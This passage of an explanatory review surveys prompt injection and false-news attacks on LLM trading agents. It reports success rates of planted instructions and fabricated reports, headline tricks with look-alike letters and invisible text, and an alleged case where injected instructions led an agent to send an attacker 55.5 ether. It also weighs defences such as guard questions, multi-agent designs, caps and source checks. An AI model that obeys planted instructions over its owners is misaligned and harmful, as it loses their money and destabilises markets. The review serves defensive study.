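An attack counts as successful here if it changes the system's action or quantity at all, even if the system buys when the attacker wanted it to sell. Of the successful attacks, 95% changed the action, not just the quantity. In a separate test with false reports of particular events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the report implied. The system never changed its decision in 150 repeated runs without a false item, so chance variation doesn't explain the results.

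The gap between false news and instructions may depend on the system. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a trading firm of several GPT-4.1 agents. In some runs they replaced a tenth of the news articles with false ones, and in others they added instructions to a tenth of the social-media posts. The false articles produced the decision the attacker wanted in 19% to 22% of cases, and the instructions in 24% to 30%. That difference could be due to chance, but the instructions did no worse than the false news.

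Fraudulent instructions can also do more damage when a system can transfer money as well as trade. Na and colleagues cite a case from March 2025 in which such instructions allegedly led an AI trading agent to send an attacker 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency.

### Which false reports worked

Wang and Saxena found that a false report's success depended heavily on its wording. When they removed signs of credibility, such as the reference to a source, from one false report, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the claim stayed the same. They tried such edits on only five reports, each with a single stock, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also cite a study of forecasting language models in which the claimed publisher of a false article made no difference.

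If the finding holds more widely, these systems will be hard to defend, because genuine news has the same signs of credibility. A system that learned to distrust those signs would miss real events.

The test system checked which company a report was about, but not whether the claim was true. Reports that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions. Giving the system more to read didn't help. On three stocks, one false report changed the decision every time, even among 240 other headlines. Those headlines were general market commentary, though, and genuine coverage that contradicted the report might have been a better defence.

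A more cautious trading rule helped with only some stocks. Across five stocks, attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the system was prompted to trade aggressively and 28% when it was prompted to be conservative. Under the conservative prompt, no attacks succeeded on the three stocks the system had been planning to leave alone, but attacks on the two it had been planning to buy still succeeded 70% of the time.

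### Larger models

The simplest defence is to use a better model. Wang and Saxena took five of the strongest attacks from their main test and repeated them on GPT-4o and on GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. The table shows how often each kind of false information succeeded.

| Model | Invented facts | Claims about market mood | Invented price indicators | Invented agreement among sources | Average |
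|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

(The average counts invented facts twice, because two of the five attacks used them.)

GPT-4o rejected the invented indicators, probably because it could compare them with the real ones in its market data. It had no such data for checking invented facts. GPT-5 was much better at resisting invented facts but worse at resisting invented indicators, so the newer model was not safer overall. Each row covers only 75 decisions across five stocks.

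A model can look safer than it is when a test labels false items as adversarial, as the tests above did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, ignored every item with such a label, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the news. Headlines of this kind changed 60% to 72% of the decisions made by three other models, from OpenAI and Google. The figures above for GPT-4o and GPT-5 may therefore be too low.

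All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may judge news better. But a model can't work out by reasoning alone whether the police arrested an executive an hour ago. It would have to look for evidence elsewhere, which takes time, and that evidence may not exist yet.

### Several agents instead of one

Some developers divide the work among several agents, hoping that one will catch another's mistake. Wang and Saxena tested three such designs, all of which end with the same trading agent:

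- In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader.
- In a debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.
- With a central aggregator, three analysts report separately on the company's finances, its price patterns and the mood of the news. The aggregator combines their reports into a summary for the trader.

A single agent changed its action in 75% of attacks. The chain lowered this to 28% and the aggregator to 9%, while debate left it at 74%. In the debates, the analysts tended to adopt the false story, so the trader saw three analysts who agreed. With the aggregator, the false story still appeared in the agents' reports in every run, but the summary was cautious enough that the trader usually didn't act on it.

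The 9% is the best result for any defence in the study, but it comes from only eight stocks and five false reports, all written in advance. The study did not test the aggregator against an attack designed to defeat it, and earlier defences have often failed against such attacks. The only tailored attack targeted the debate, where attacks already succeeded too often for tailoring to make much difference.

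It is also unclear whether the aggregator would dismiss true news, such as an accurate report of an arrest. Wang and Saxena put its false-positive rate at about zero because it made the same decisions as the single agent when there was no attack. But they compared only eight such decisions, and only one was a trade.

Na and colleagues give a reason to doubt that central designs are generally safer. Using five assets in the first quarter of 2026, they compared four ways of connecting three analysts, who covered prices, social media and news. The table shows how often false articles produced the decision the attacker wanted, counting only days when the system would otherwise have decided something else. Qwen3 is an open-weight model from Alibaba.

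| Model and attacker's aim | Majority vote | Analysts revise, then combine | Chain | One central decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3, sell | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3, buy | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |

Majority voting was the safest design in three of the four rows and the least safe in the other. With three analysts, two votes decide. When the attacker wanted GPT-4.1 to buy, at least one of the other analysts already favoured buying on 45% of the days. On those days, deceiving one more analyst could create a majority. The last row is less certain because Qwen3 usually chose to buy without being attacked, which left few days to test the attack.

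The central design was never much worse than the others against false news. It did much worse when Na and colleagues tampered with the price analyst's instructions, which requires access to the system. In that test with GPT-4.1, attempts to cause a sale succeeded 56% of the time with the central design and 0.3% of the time with a vote.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer campaign. For a month in late 2021, the attacker flooded the social-media feed with negative posts about Apple, which made up 15% to 75% of what the social-media analyst read. A single GPT-4o-mini agent lost 5 to 6 percentage points of return over the month. A system with three analysts and one coordinator lost 0.6 to 4.4 points.

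Two more elaborate designs did better, each losing at most 1.3 points. In one, a coordinator looked only for good news, another looked only for bad news, and a third agent combined their assessments. In the other, three coordinators each weighed a different pair of sources, and another agent gave less weight to any assessment that differed from the others. The ranking was broadly the same with a second language model.

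That is encouraging, but Sua and colleagues tested one stock in one month, and their attacker didn't adapt to the defence. Since negative posts lowered the returns, holding Apple was evidently profitable at the time. A design that gives little weight to bad news would do well in such a month even if it couldn't tell true bad news from false. The researchers say the results could be quite different in a falling market.

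### A system that asks narrow questions

The most recent test, *Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, November 2026), gives the language model a much smaller role. The model reads each news item and answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether the event will help or harm the company. It also answers two guard questions about whether the item contains instructions or promotion. Ordinary code then chooses about 20 stocks a week from the 100 most traded in the S&P 500 and limits how much the news can affect that choice.

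The attacker knew the design and could plant any number of items under any author's name, but could not alter prices or other trusted data. Most attacks tried to get a stock onto the list. The table shows how often some of them succeeded.

| Planted item | Without guard questions | With guard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to AI readers | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Hidden instructions | 4.4% | 0.0% |
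| Fabricated fact | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| False press release | 37.4% | 31.5% |

The guard questions stopped the instructions completely but did nothing against fabricated facts. Attacks meant to remove a stock from the portfolio or halve the holding succeeded 57% of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that the limit in the code, rather than the model that read the news, contained the damage.

This attacker knew the design, but the researchers fixed the planted texts in advance and didn't improve them by trial and error. In a small extra test on a different reading model, the attacker could query the model 64 times per item, and raised its rating of the news by a full level for 70% of the 30 items. The main tests also used GPT-4.1 mini, a model from April 2025, so they don't show how the strongest current models would do.

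Having the model read all of a stock's news together, instead of item by item, cut the success rate of attacks to get a stock onto the list from 10.5% to 0.1%, but true good news would have had as little effect as false. The code uses past returns to set the weight given to the model's judgments. In 99% of weeks, the weight for this version of the model meant that good news did not count in a stock's favour. When the researchers reversed the weight, attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time.

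A firm might decide that news isn't worth the risk. In this test, the model's judgments didn't detectably improve the weekly choice of stocks. Much of the news was also late. Of the earnings items that the researchers could match to an official filing, 72% appeared after the filing, by a median of 32 minutes. A fund that trades weekly could perhaps ignore such news without losing much, but a firm whose strategy is to react to news first could not.

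### Why a filter can't judge a report by its text alone

A firm could also try to remove false reports before the model reads them. Wang and Saxena argue that this can't work if the filter looks only at the text of one item. Their argument has four premises:

1. The filter's verdict depends on the words of that item and on nothing else.
2. An attacker can write a false report in the same form as a true one, with the same kind of claim, source and tone.
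3. If two groups of reports look the same to the filter, it must block the same share of each.
4. A system that trades on news needs to receive the true reports.

It follows that a filter strict enough to stop the false reports would also stop the true ones that the system needs. The third premise has an exact mathematical form. If F is the share of false reports that the filter blocks and T the share of true ones, then

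F − T ≤ V,

where V measures how much the wording of the two groups differs. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose V is 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of false reports must then block at least 80% of true ones. A larger or better-trained filter can't get round this limit, because V depends on the reports and not on the filter.

Wang and Saxena offer only indirect evidence that attackers can match true reports that closely. They found that false reports depend on signs of credibility which true ones share, but they didn't build a filter or measure how well one could separate the two groups. Careless attackers probably leave traces in their wording, but a careful one could copy the style of an old true report and change only the name and the date.

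Firms also differ in how much they need true reports. If 19 out of 20 dramatic posts from unknown accounts were false, one firm might be willing to block them all and miss the true one. But for a firm that earns its money by reacting first, that true post could be the most valuable of the day.

The argument covers only filters that read one item by itself. The limit doesn't apply to a defence that uses further information, for example by comparing the report with market prices, waiting for another outlet to confirm it or requiring a signed source. Such checks can still fail, for example when several posts that agree all come from the same attacker.

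The argument also doesn't cover attacks that can be detected from the form of the text. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in two ways that readers can't see. They replaced letters in a company's name with look-alikes from another alphabet, so that the system didn't connect the headline with the stock, or they added invisible text that reversed the headline's sentiment. The first method succeeded against FinBERT, a language model for financial text, 99% of the time, and the second 67%. Ordinary headlines don't need mixed alphabets or invisible text, so a simple filter could check for both.

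Some misleading news contains no false statement. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) uses a language model to write misleading financial news and refines it based on how a trading agent reacts. One of its methods rewrites an item in a stronger tone without changing any fact, so even a perfect fact-checker would let it through. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), 69% of all the items it produced reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. Those tests used Bitcoin in a simulated market.

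The survey also describes an experiment on language models that set prices for a seller. A rival changed how the market data was presented but none of the numbers, and the models' prices shifted. The researchers could recognise the attacked runs from the models' internal activity. That might help a defender who runs an open model, but the activity didn't show which of the resulting prices were harmful.

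### What a false report costs and earns

Changing a trading system's decisions doesn't necessarily make it lose money. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent $5,000 to trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks in a replay of one October. It earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with fake news, so fake news lowered its return by more than real news had raised it. The test covered only that month and left out trading fees. The researchers also describe a second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, as more stable under fake news. Readers can't check this comparison because the results table gives no figure for that agent without the attack.

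The table sets this beside other estimates of what an attack does to its victim.

| Study | Attack | Effect on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Fake news for a month | Return of 5.3% instead of 11.6% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Altered headlines on one day in 14 months | Annual return lower by up to 17.7 percentage points |
| Na and colleagues | One decision changed by false articles | Median change of $0 on $100,000 |
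| Na and colleagues | False articles for three months, majority vote | Lead over simply holding the asset cut from 12.3 to 0.3 points |
| Wang and Saxena | One false report | Average change of +$30 (good news) or +$125 (bad news) on $10,000 |
| Wang and Saxena | Repeated false reports for two months | Average change of +$1,309 (good news) or −$309 (bad news) on $10,000 |

The figure of 17.7 points is the worst case, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* gives the average as 3.67 points. The system Rizvani and colleagues attacked still made a profit, so its owner might not have noticed anything wrong.

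A single false report usually did little harm, and in Wang and Saxena's tests the victim apparently gained a little on average. An attacker can make a system buy, but whether the purchase loses money depends on how the price then moves. Wang and Saxena's repeated good news came while most of the six stocks they tested were rising, and a large gain in one of them, the chip maker Micron, accounts for most of the average. The system also took on more risk, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper than without the attack.

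Longer campaigns are more worrying. In the three-month test by Na and colleagues, the majority-vote design made the most money when there was no attack, but lost nearly all its advantage when attacked. For the design with one central decision, the lead over holding the asset fell from 5.4 to 1.4 points. A firm that chose its design by past profit alone could have picked the one most vulnerable to false news.

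None of these figures measures the attacker's profit. Wang and Saxena estimate that posting a false report costs less than a cent, but the attacker also needs capital and a broker to profit from the victim's trade.

Even with both, an attacker would gain little from deceiving one victim. In the tests, a false report led the system to trade about $16,000 of stock, out of the $20,000 it could spend including borrowed money. Wang and Saxena estimate that an order of this size moves the price of a thinly traded stock enough to cost the victim $5 to $20, and less for a large company's stock. The attacker could capture only part of that loss.

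If a thousand systems acted on the same post, they would place about $16 million of orders. At around $10 per system, the price effect would total about $10,000, or more if the orders arrived within the same few seconds. This assumes that all thousand systems react alike. The models from three companies all proved vulnerable, but they changed their decisions at rates between 46% and 72%, and nobody has published a count of how many real trading systems would act on the same post. For a large stock that people also trade, $16 million may not move the price much. The attacker would do better if the false report also convinced human traders, as the Associated Press tweet apparently did.

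## What can checks outside the model add?

Checks outside the model can limit the damage when someone fools it, and some can stop a particular kind of attack before it gets that far. No single check closes all three ways in (a corrupted feed, real orders and false news), and researchers have tested very few of them against an attacker. A rough formula shows where they could help:

expected loss = number of attempts × share that succeed × loss per success.

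Adversarial training, detectors and certified guarantees are meant to make attempts to fool a model less likely to succeed. Laws against manipulation are meant to reduce the number of attempts by making people fear punishment. Position limits reduce the loss from each successful attempt. A firm with strict limits can survive with a model that is easy to fool, but the model still makes the wrong decision when it is fooled.

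### Comparing price feeds

Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a trader buy market data from several brokers, compare the prices and discard any that don't match. They did not test this, but it would work against their attack, because a hacker who adds 3.6 cents to the price of a $141 share in one broker's feed leaves the other feeds unchanged, and the trader would see the difference. Unlike a statistical detector, the comparison needs no examples of attacks and no model of normal prices.

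If two feeds disagree, a trader can tell that something is wrong, but not which price is false. With three feeds, the trader can use the middle price. Suppose two uncorrupted feeds show $141.00 and $141.01. Whatever price an attacker makes the third one show, the middle price stays within that range, so the attacker can't shift it by more than a cent. This holds as long as only one feed is corrupt.

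The protection gets weaker when untampered feeds disagree. Nehemya and colleagues point out that technical faults and time differences between brokers cause such mismatches. If one feed runs a second late and the price has just moved five cents, the resulting gap is larger than the attack's change to the price. A trader who discards every mismatch then loses data at the busiest moments, but tolerating gaps of five cents lets the attack through. Matching prices by the exchange's own timestamps would help, but the system would have to wait for the slowest feed. That delay would probably be acceptable for a model that reads one-minute prices, but not for one that reads the order book every hundredth of a second.

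Subscribing to several data sources may cost too much for an individual trader. Nehemya and colleagues expect some traders to accept the risk of an attack instead. Regulators have more time and could expose a dishonest broker by comparing many brokers' records, but only after its customers had traded on the false prices.

The feeds being compared also need separate origins, because two brokers who resell data from the same compromised supplier will report the same false price. Even with separate origins, the comparison can't detect malware that later alters prices inside the trader's own software.

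Comparing data feeds doesn't protect against attacks that use real orders. If an attacker offers 5,000 Ford shares at $9.01, every untampered feed reports the offer correctly, so the feeds agree. Detecting false news requires a different kind of comparison.

### Checking where news comes from

Wang and Saxena propose that a trading system act only on claims that the company concerned has signed, for example by matching a report to a document in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. This would stop the system from acting on an unknown account's post about an arrested chief executive. They have not tested the idea, and such checks seem to be rare. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading schemes, they found none that both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other outlets.

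A signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is true, so a dishonest company could still sign a false one. Much important news, such as a report of explosions at the White House, also does not originate with a company, so nobody could sign it in the way a company signs its accounts.

The delay from waiting for a company's own filing or announcement depends on the kind of news. For earnings it may be small, since *Track or Follow?* found that most of the earnings news items it could match to a filing appeared after the filing. A system that read the filings directly would often get the figures sooner. For breaking news the delay is much longer, because a company is unlikely to announce its chief executive's arrest, for example, before reporters do.

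Wang and Saxena also propose waiting until independent outlets agree. Suppose each outlet has a 10% chance of publishing a given false report. If two outlets decide independently, the chance that both publish it is 1%. If the second outlet copies the first outlet half the time and otherwise decides independently, the chance rises to 5.5%.

An attacker can also post from several accounts, so the reports need to have separate origins, which is hard for software to establish in a few seconds. Waiting longer would help, but other traders may have acted on the news by then. The aggregator that Wang and Saxena tested isn't evidence for this proposal, because its three analysts all read the same feed.

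### Capping what one item can do

A system could instead require stronger evidence for larger trades and limit the fraction of the portfolio that any single unverified news item can change. The system then wouldn't have to decide whether the item is true. Wang and Saxena didn't test this proposal either.

The tested system could spend $20,000, so a cap of 5% of that amount would have cut its trade on one false report from about $16,000 to $1,000. If the price then moved 3% against the trade, the loss would be $30 instead of about $480.

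The cap might barely change the attack success rate, because Wang and Saxena count any change of action or quantity as a success. By that measure, a cap that removed more than 90% of the loss could look ineffective. Tests of caps should therefore measure financial losses as well as changed decisions.

An attacker could get round a cap on each item by posting more items. Sixteen false reports could rebuild the $16,000 position, and one report about each of twenty stocks could commit the whole $20,000. A firm can prevent this by capping the total effect of unverified news at, say, $1,000 a day. But an attacker could then use up the $1,000 with a false report in the morning, and the system would ignore true but unverified news in the afternoon.

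A cap on sales can be expensive when bad news is true. Suppose the system holds $16,000 of a stock when a genuine report of fraud appears, and it may sell only $1,000 until someone confirms the report. If the price falls 20% in the meantime, the remaining $15,000 loses $3,000, some of which a faster sale might have saved. A looser cap would reduce this loss, but it would also let false bad news trigger larger sales.

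*Track or Follow?* comes closest to testing a check outside the model. The limit in its code contained the damage but let through most attacks meant to remove a stock or halve the holding. Wang and Saxena expect firms to adopt caps before signed news or independent feeds, because caps need only modest software changes.

A general limit on position size also helps against a corrupted feed or misleading orders, since it applies whatever caused the model's error. But unless the firm can recognise suspicious inputs to a price-prediction model, it has to apply the limit every day and so trade less even on good forecasts.

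### Controls at brokers and exchanges

US law already requires some limits outside the model. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted a rule for brokers with direct access to an exchange. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker must check, before an order enters the market, that the order would not take the customer over a preset credit limit, or the broker itself over a capital limit. The broker must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. These checks apply to every order, whether a person or a program placed it.

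These controls could stop a fooled system that sends the same order a thousand times. They would probably not stop the $16,000 trade. The limits restrict how much a customer can risk without checking whether the customer has a good reason to trade, and this account has enough money for the order, which is of ordinary size and at the market price.

Some limits cover many customers at once. When a small broker sends its customers' orders through a larger one, the larger broker sets a credit limit for the small broker as a whole. A sudden rush of orders from thousands of deceived accounts might reach that limit, but the limit has to be high enough for an ordinary busy day. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) also allows finer limits for a sector or a single security, where appropriate. A limit on each stock would be more useful against a false report about one company.

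Brokers don't always apply the rule well. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a 2026 review by the industry body that oversees US brokers, lists problems such as unreasonable capital limits and price checks that leave out some order types. In 2013 the trading firm Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle SEC charges that it had broken the rule, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

European law has similar requirements. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment markets, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a trading venue must enforce preset trading and credit limits and monitor the clients' trading. According to Markets Media, the firm's controls must also prevent trading that could contribute to a disorderly market. This requirement goes beyond protecting the firm's own money, but a single firm may not be able to tell that its clients' modest orders are part of a much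 larger rush.

Exchanges can restrict or halt trading. Limit up-limit down rules block trades in a US stock outside a band around its recent price, and market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all stocks after a large fall. A halt gives people time to deny a false report, but it comes only after prices have moved. The false Associated Press tweet of 2013 lowered the S&P 500 by about 1%, far short of the 7% fall that triggers a market-wide halt. An attack that costs one victim a few hundred dollars would not trigger either safeguard.

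### Law and surveillance

The US ban on spoofing, as quoted by the CFTC, the US regulator of futures and other derivatives, covers only trading on the markets that the CFTC oversees. King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a law firm's guide, explains that spoofing is a specific civil and criminal offence in commodities trading. Securities laws don't mention it by name, although prosecutors can use them against similar behaviour. Someone who faked orders for Ford shares would therefore face a less direct ban than someone who faked orders for oil futures.

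Prosecutors must also prove that the trader already meant to cancel the order when placing it. An attacker who computes a misleading schedule of orders but is willing to let them trade may not have that intent. Other rules against manipulation might still apply.

Punishment can come long after the offence. In July 2013 the CFTC imposed its first financial penalty under the ban, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Panther Energy Trading and its principal, Michael Coscia, had to pay $2.8 million for trading that took place in 2011. A case like this may discourage other traders, but it can't reverse the victims' decisions. Deterrence also works only on people who expect to be identified and have something to lose. The threat of losing a trading licence, for example, would probably not have deterred the group behind the Associated Press tweet.

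Regulators already treat manipulation through social media as market manipulation, according to Wang and Saxena, so the law doesn't need a new offence for posts that target machines. But false news leaves different evidence from fake orders. The person who writes the post doesn't have to place any suspicious orders, and the deceived systems place genuine ones, so the resulting burst of trading can look like real interest in the stock.

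An attacker who wants to profit needs a trading account, which investigators can look for. They would have to connect the post with someone who traded just before it, perhaps through another broker or in another country. A single broker sees only its own customers' trades, so this is mainly a job for exchanges and regulators. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communication. Such tools might help investigators find the connection sooner, though probably not before the systems misled by the post had traded.

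### When many systems react alike

Limits on each firm work best when firms make different mistakes. If one system buys by mistake while another sells, their orders partly cancel. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe what happens when the mistakes are similar. They separate the part of each system's trade that moves the price towards its true value from the rest. If σ² is the variance of that remaining part for one system, ρ is the average correlation between systems and N is the number of systems, then

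variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as more systems join the market. To measure the second, the researchers gave seven language models 64 invented market situations. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were added. This implies a correlation of about 0.48.

More capable models behaved more alike. Models from the same company were not clearly more alike than models from different companies, so buying from different suppliers may not give a market much variety. All 21 pairs in the comparison came from the same seven models, so the statistics probably make the result look more certain than it is.

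The formula shows how a cap on each account can fail. Suppose 10,000 accounts each buy or sell $1,000 of one stock after an unverified report. The table gives the typical imbalance between buying and selling (one standard deviation) when each account is equally likely to do either.

| Correlation between accounts | Typical imbalance |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 |
| 0.48 | $6.9 million |
| 1 | $10 million |

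Every account stays within its cap in all three rows. The 0.48 comes from ordinary market situations, so it is only a guide to how the systems would react to a false report. A report written to make them all buy might bring their behaviour closer to the last row.

Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market with one asset, in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was sound, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value if language models made up a larger share of the traders. An earlier experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), likewise found that language models priced an asset near its fundamental value and were less prone to bubbles than people. But their strategies also varied less than people's.

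The results reversed when the information was false. In each round, Ross and colleagues gave every model eight comments, all claiming that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

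This was a severe test because every model received the comments in every round, the comments said to trade on the lower value, and no outlet contradicted them. Real markets also contain people and simpler programs, which might trade the other way. The experiment shows that a shared false story can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but not how many systems in a real market would have to act on it to cause harm.

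Wang and Saxena don't know that number either, because their tests left out the effect of the systems' own orders on the price. They describe how a rush could grow as the first purchases raise the price and programs that follow trends join in. In a fall, the price reaches the levels at which other traders have set stop-loss orders, which sell automatically to limit a loss. Together, these sales push the price down further. A post timed just before the close could also distort the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings and which settles some derivatives.

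A limit that works across firms would have to respond to their combined orders. Circuit breakers do this indirectly, by reacting to the price. Surveillance could do it earlier if someone could see orders from many brokers as they arrived and recognise that they had a common cause. However, thousands of systems buying after a true announcement would look much the same.

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

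The Bank of England has discussed these risks repeatedly. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that AI trading programs might find and exploit weaknesses in other firms' programs. This is close to an adversarial attack with an AI system as the attacker. News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, a copy of a press report, says the committee also thought such programs could help with collusion or other manipulation.

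In October 2025 committee member Jonathan Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was testing whether AI agents might herd by all trading the same way at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected lawmakers' criticism that it was waiting to see what happened.

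In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026). She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could make a stressed market more volatile. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models. She also said that existing rules were written without autonomous agents in mind, and that a person can't realistically approve everything these agents do.

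Breeden's most immediate worry was AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. Breeden didn't mention altered price feeds in the speech, but better hacking tools could make it easier to break into a broker.

The warnings continued in the autumn. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall now saw a danger of collusion, higher volatility and a loss of liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much). The committee's November assessment covered agents in different institutions that respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Wang and Saxena note that US lawmakers have begun asking the SEC how it will supervise AI agents that trade for retail customers.

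These warnings mostly cover what AI agents might do by themselves or to one another. They cover much less about an outsider who feeds the agents false information, although the resulting rush of orders could look the same. *Project Logos* (2026) may help to fill part of this gap. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate language models that manage investments and learn which conditions make the models' decisions more or less alike. The project's description doesn't mention an attacker, but researchers could add one by giving every simulated manager the same false report.

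A kill switch for AI trading would need similar tests. It could stop a rush that limits at individual firms had not stopped. But if a false report were enough to trigger it, an attacker could use it to shut down trading.
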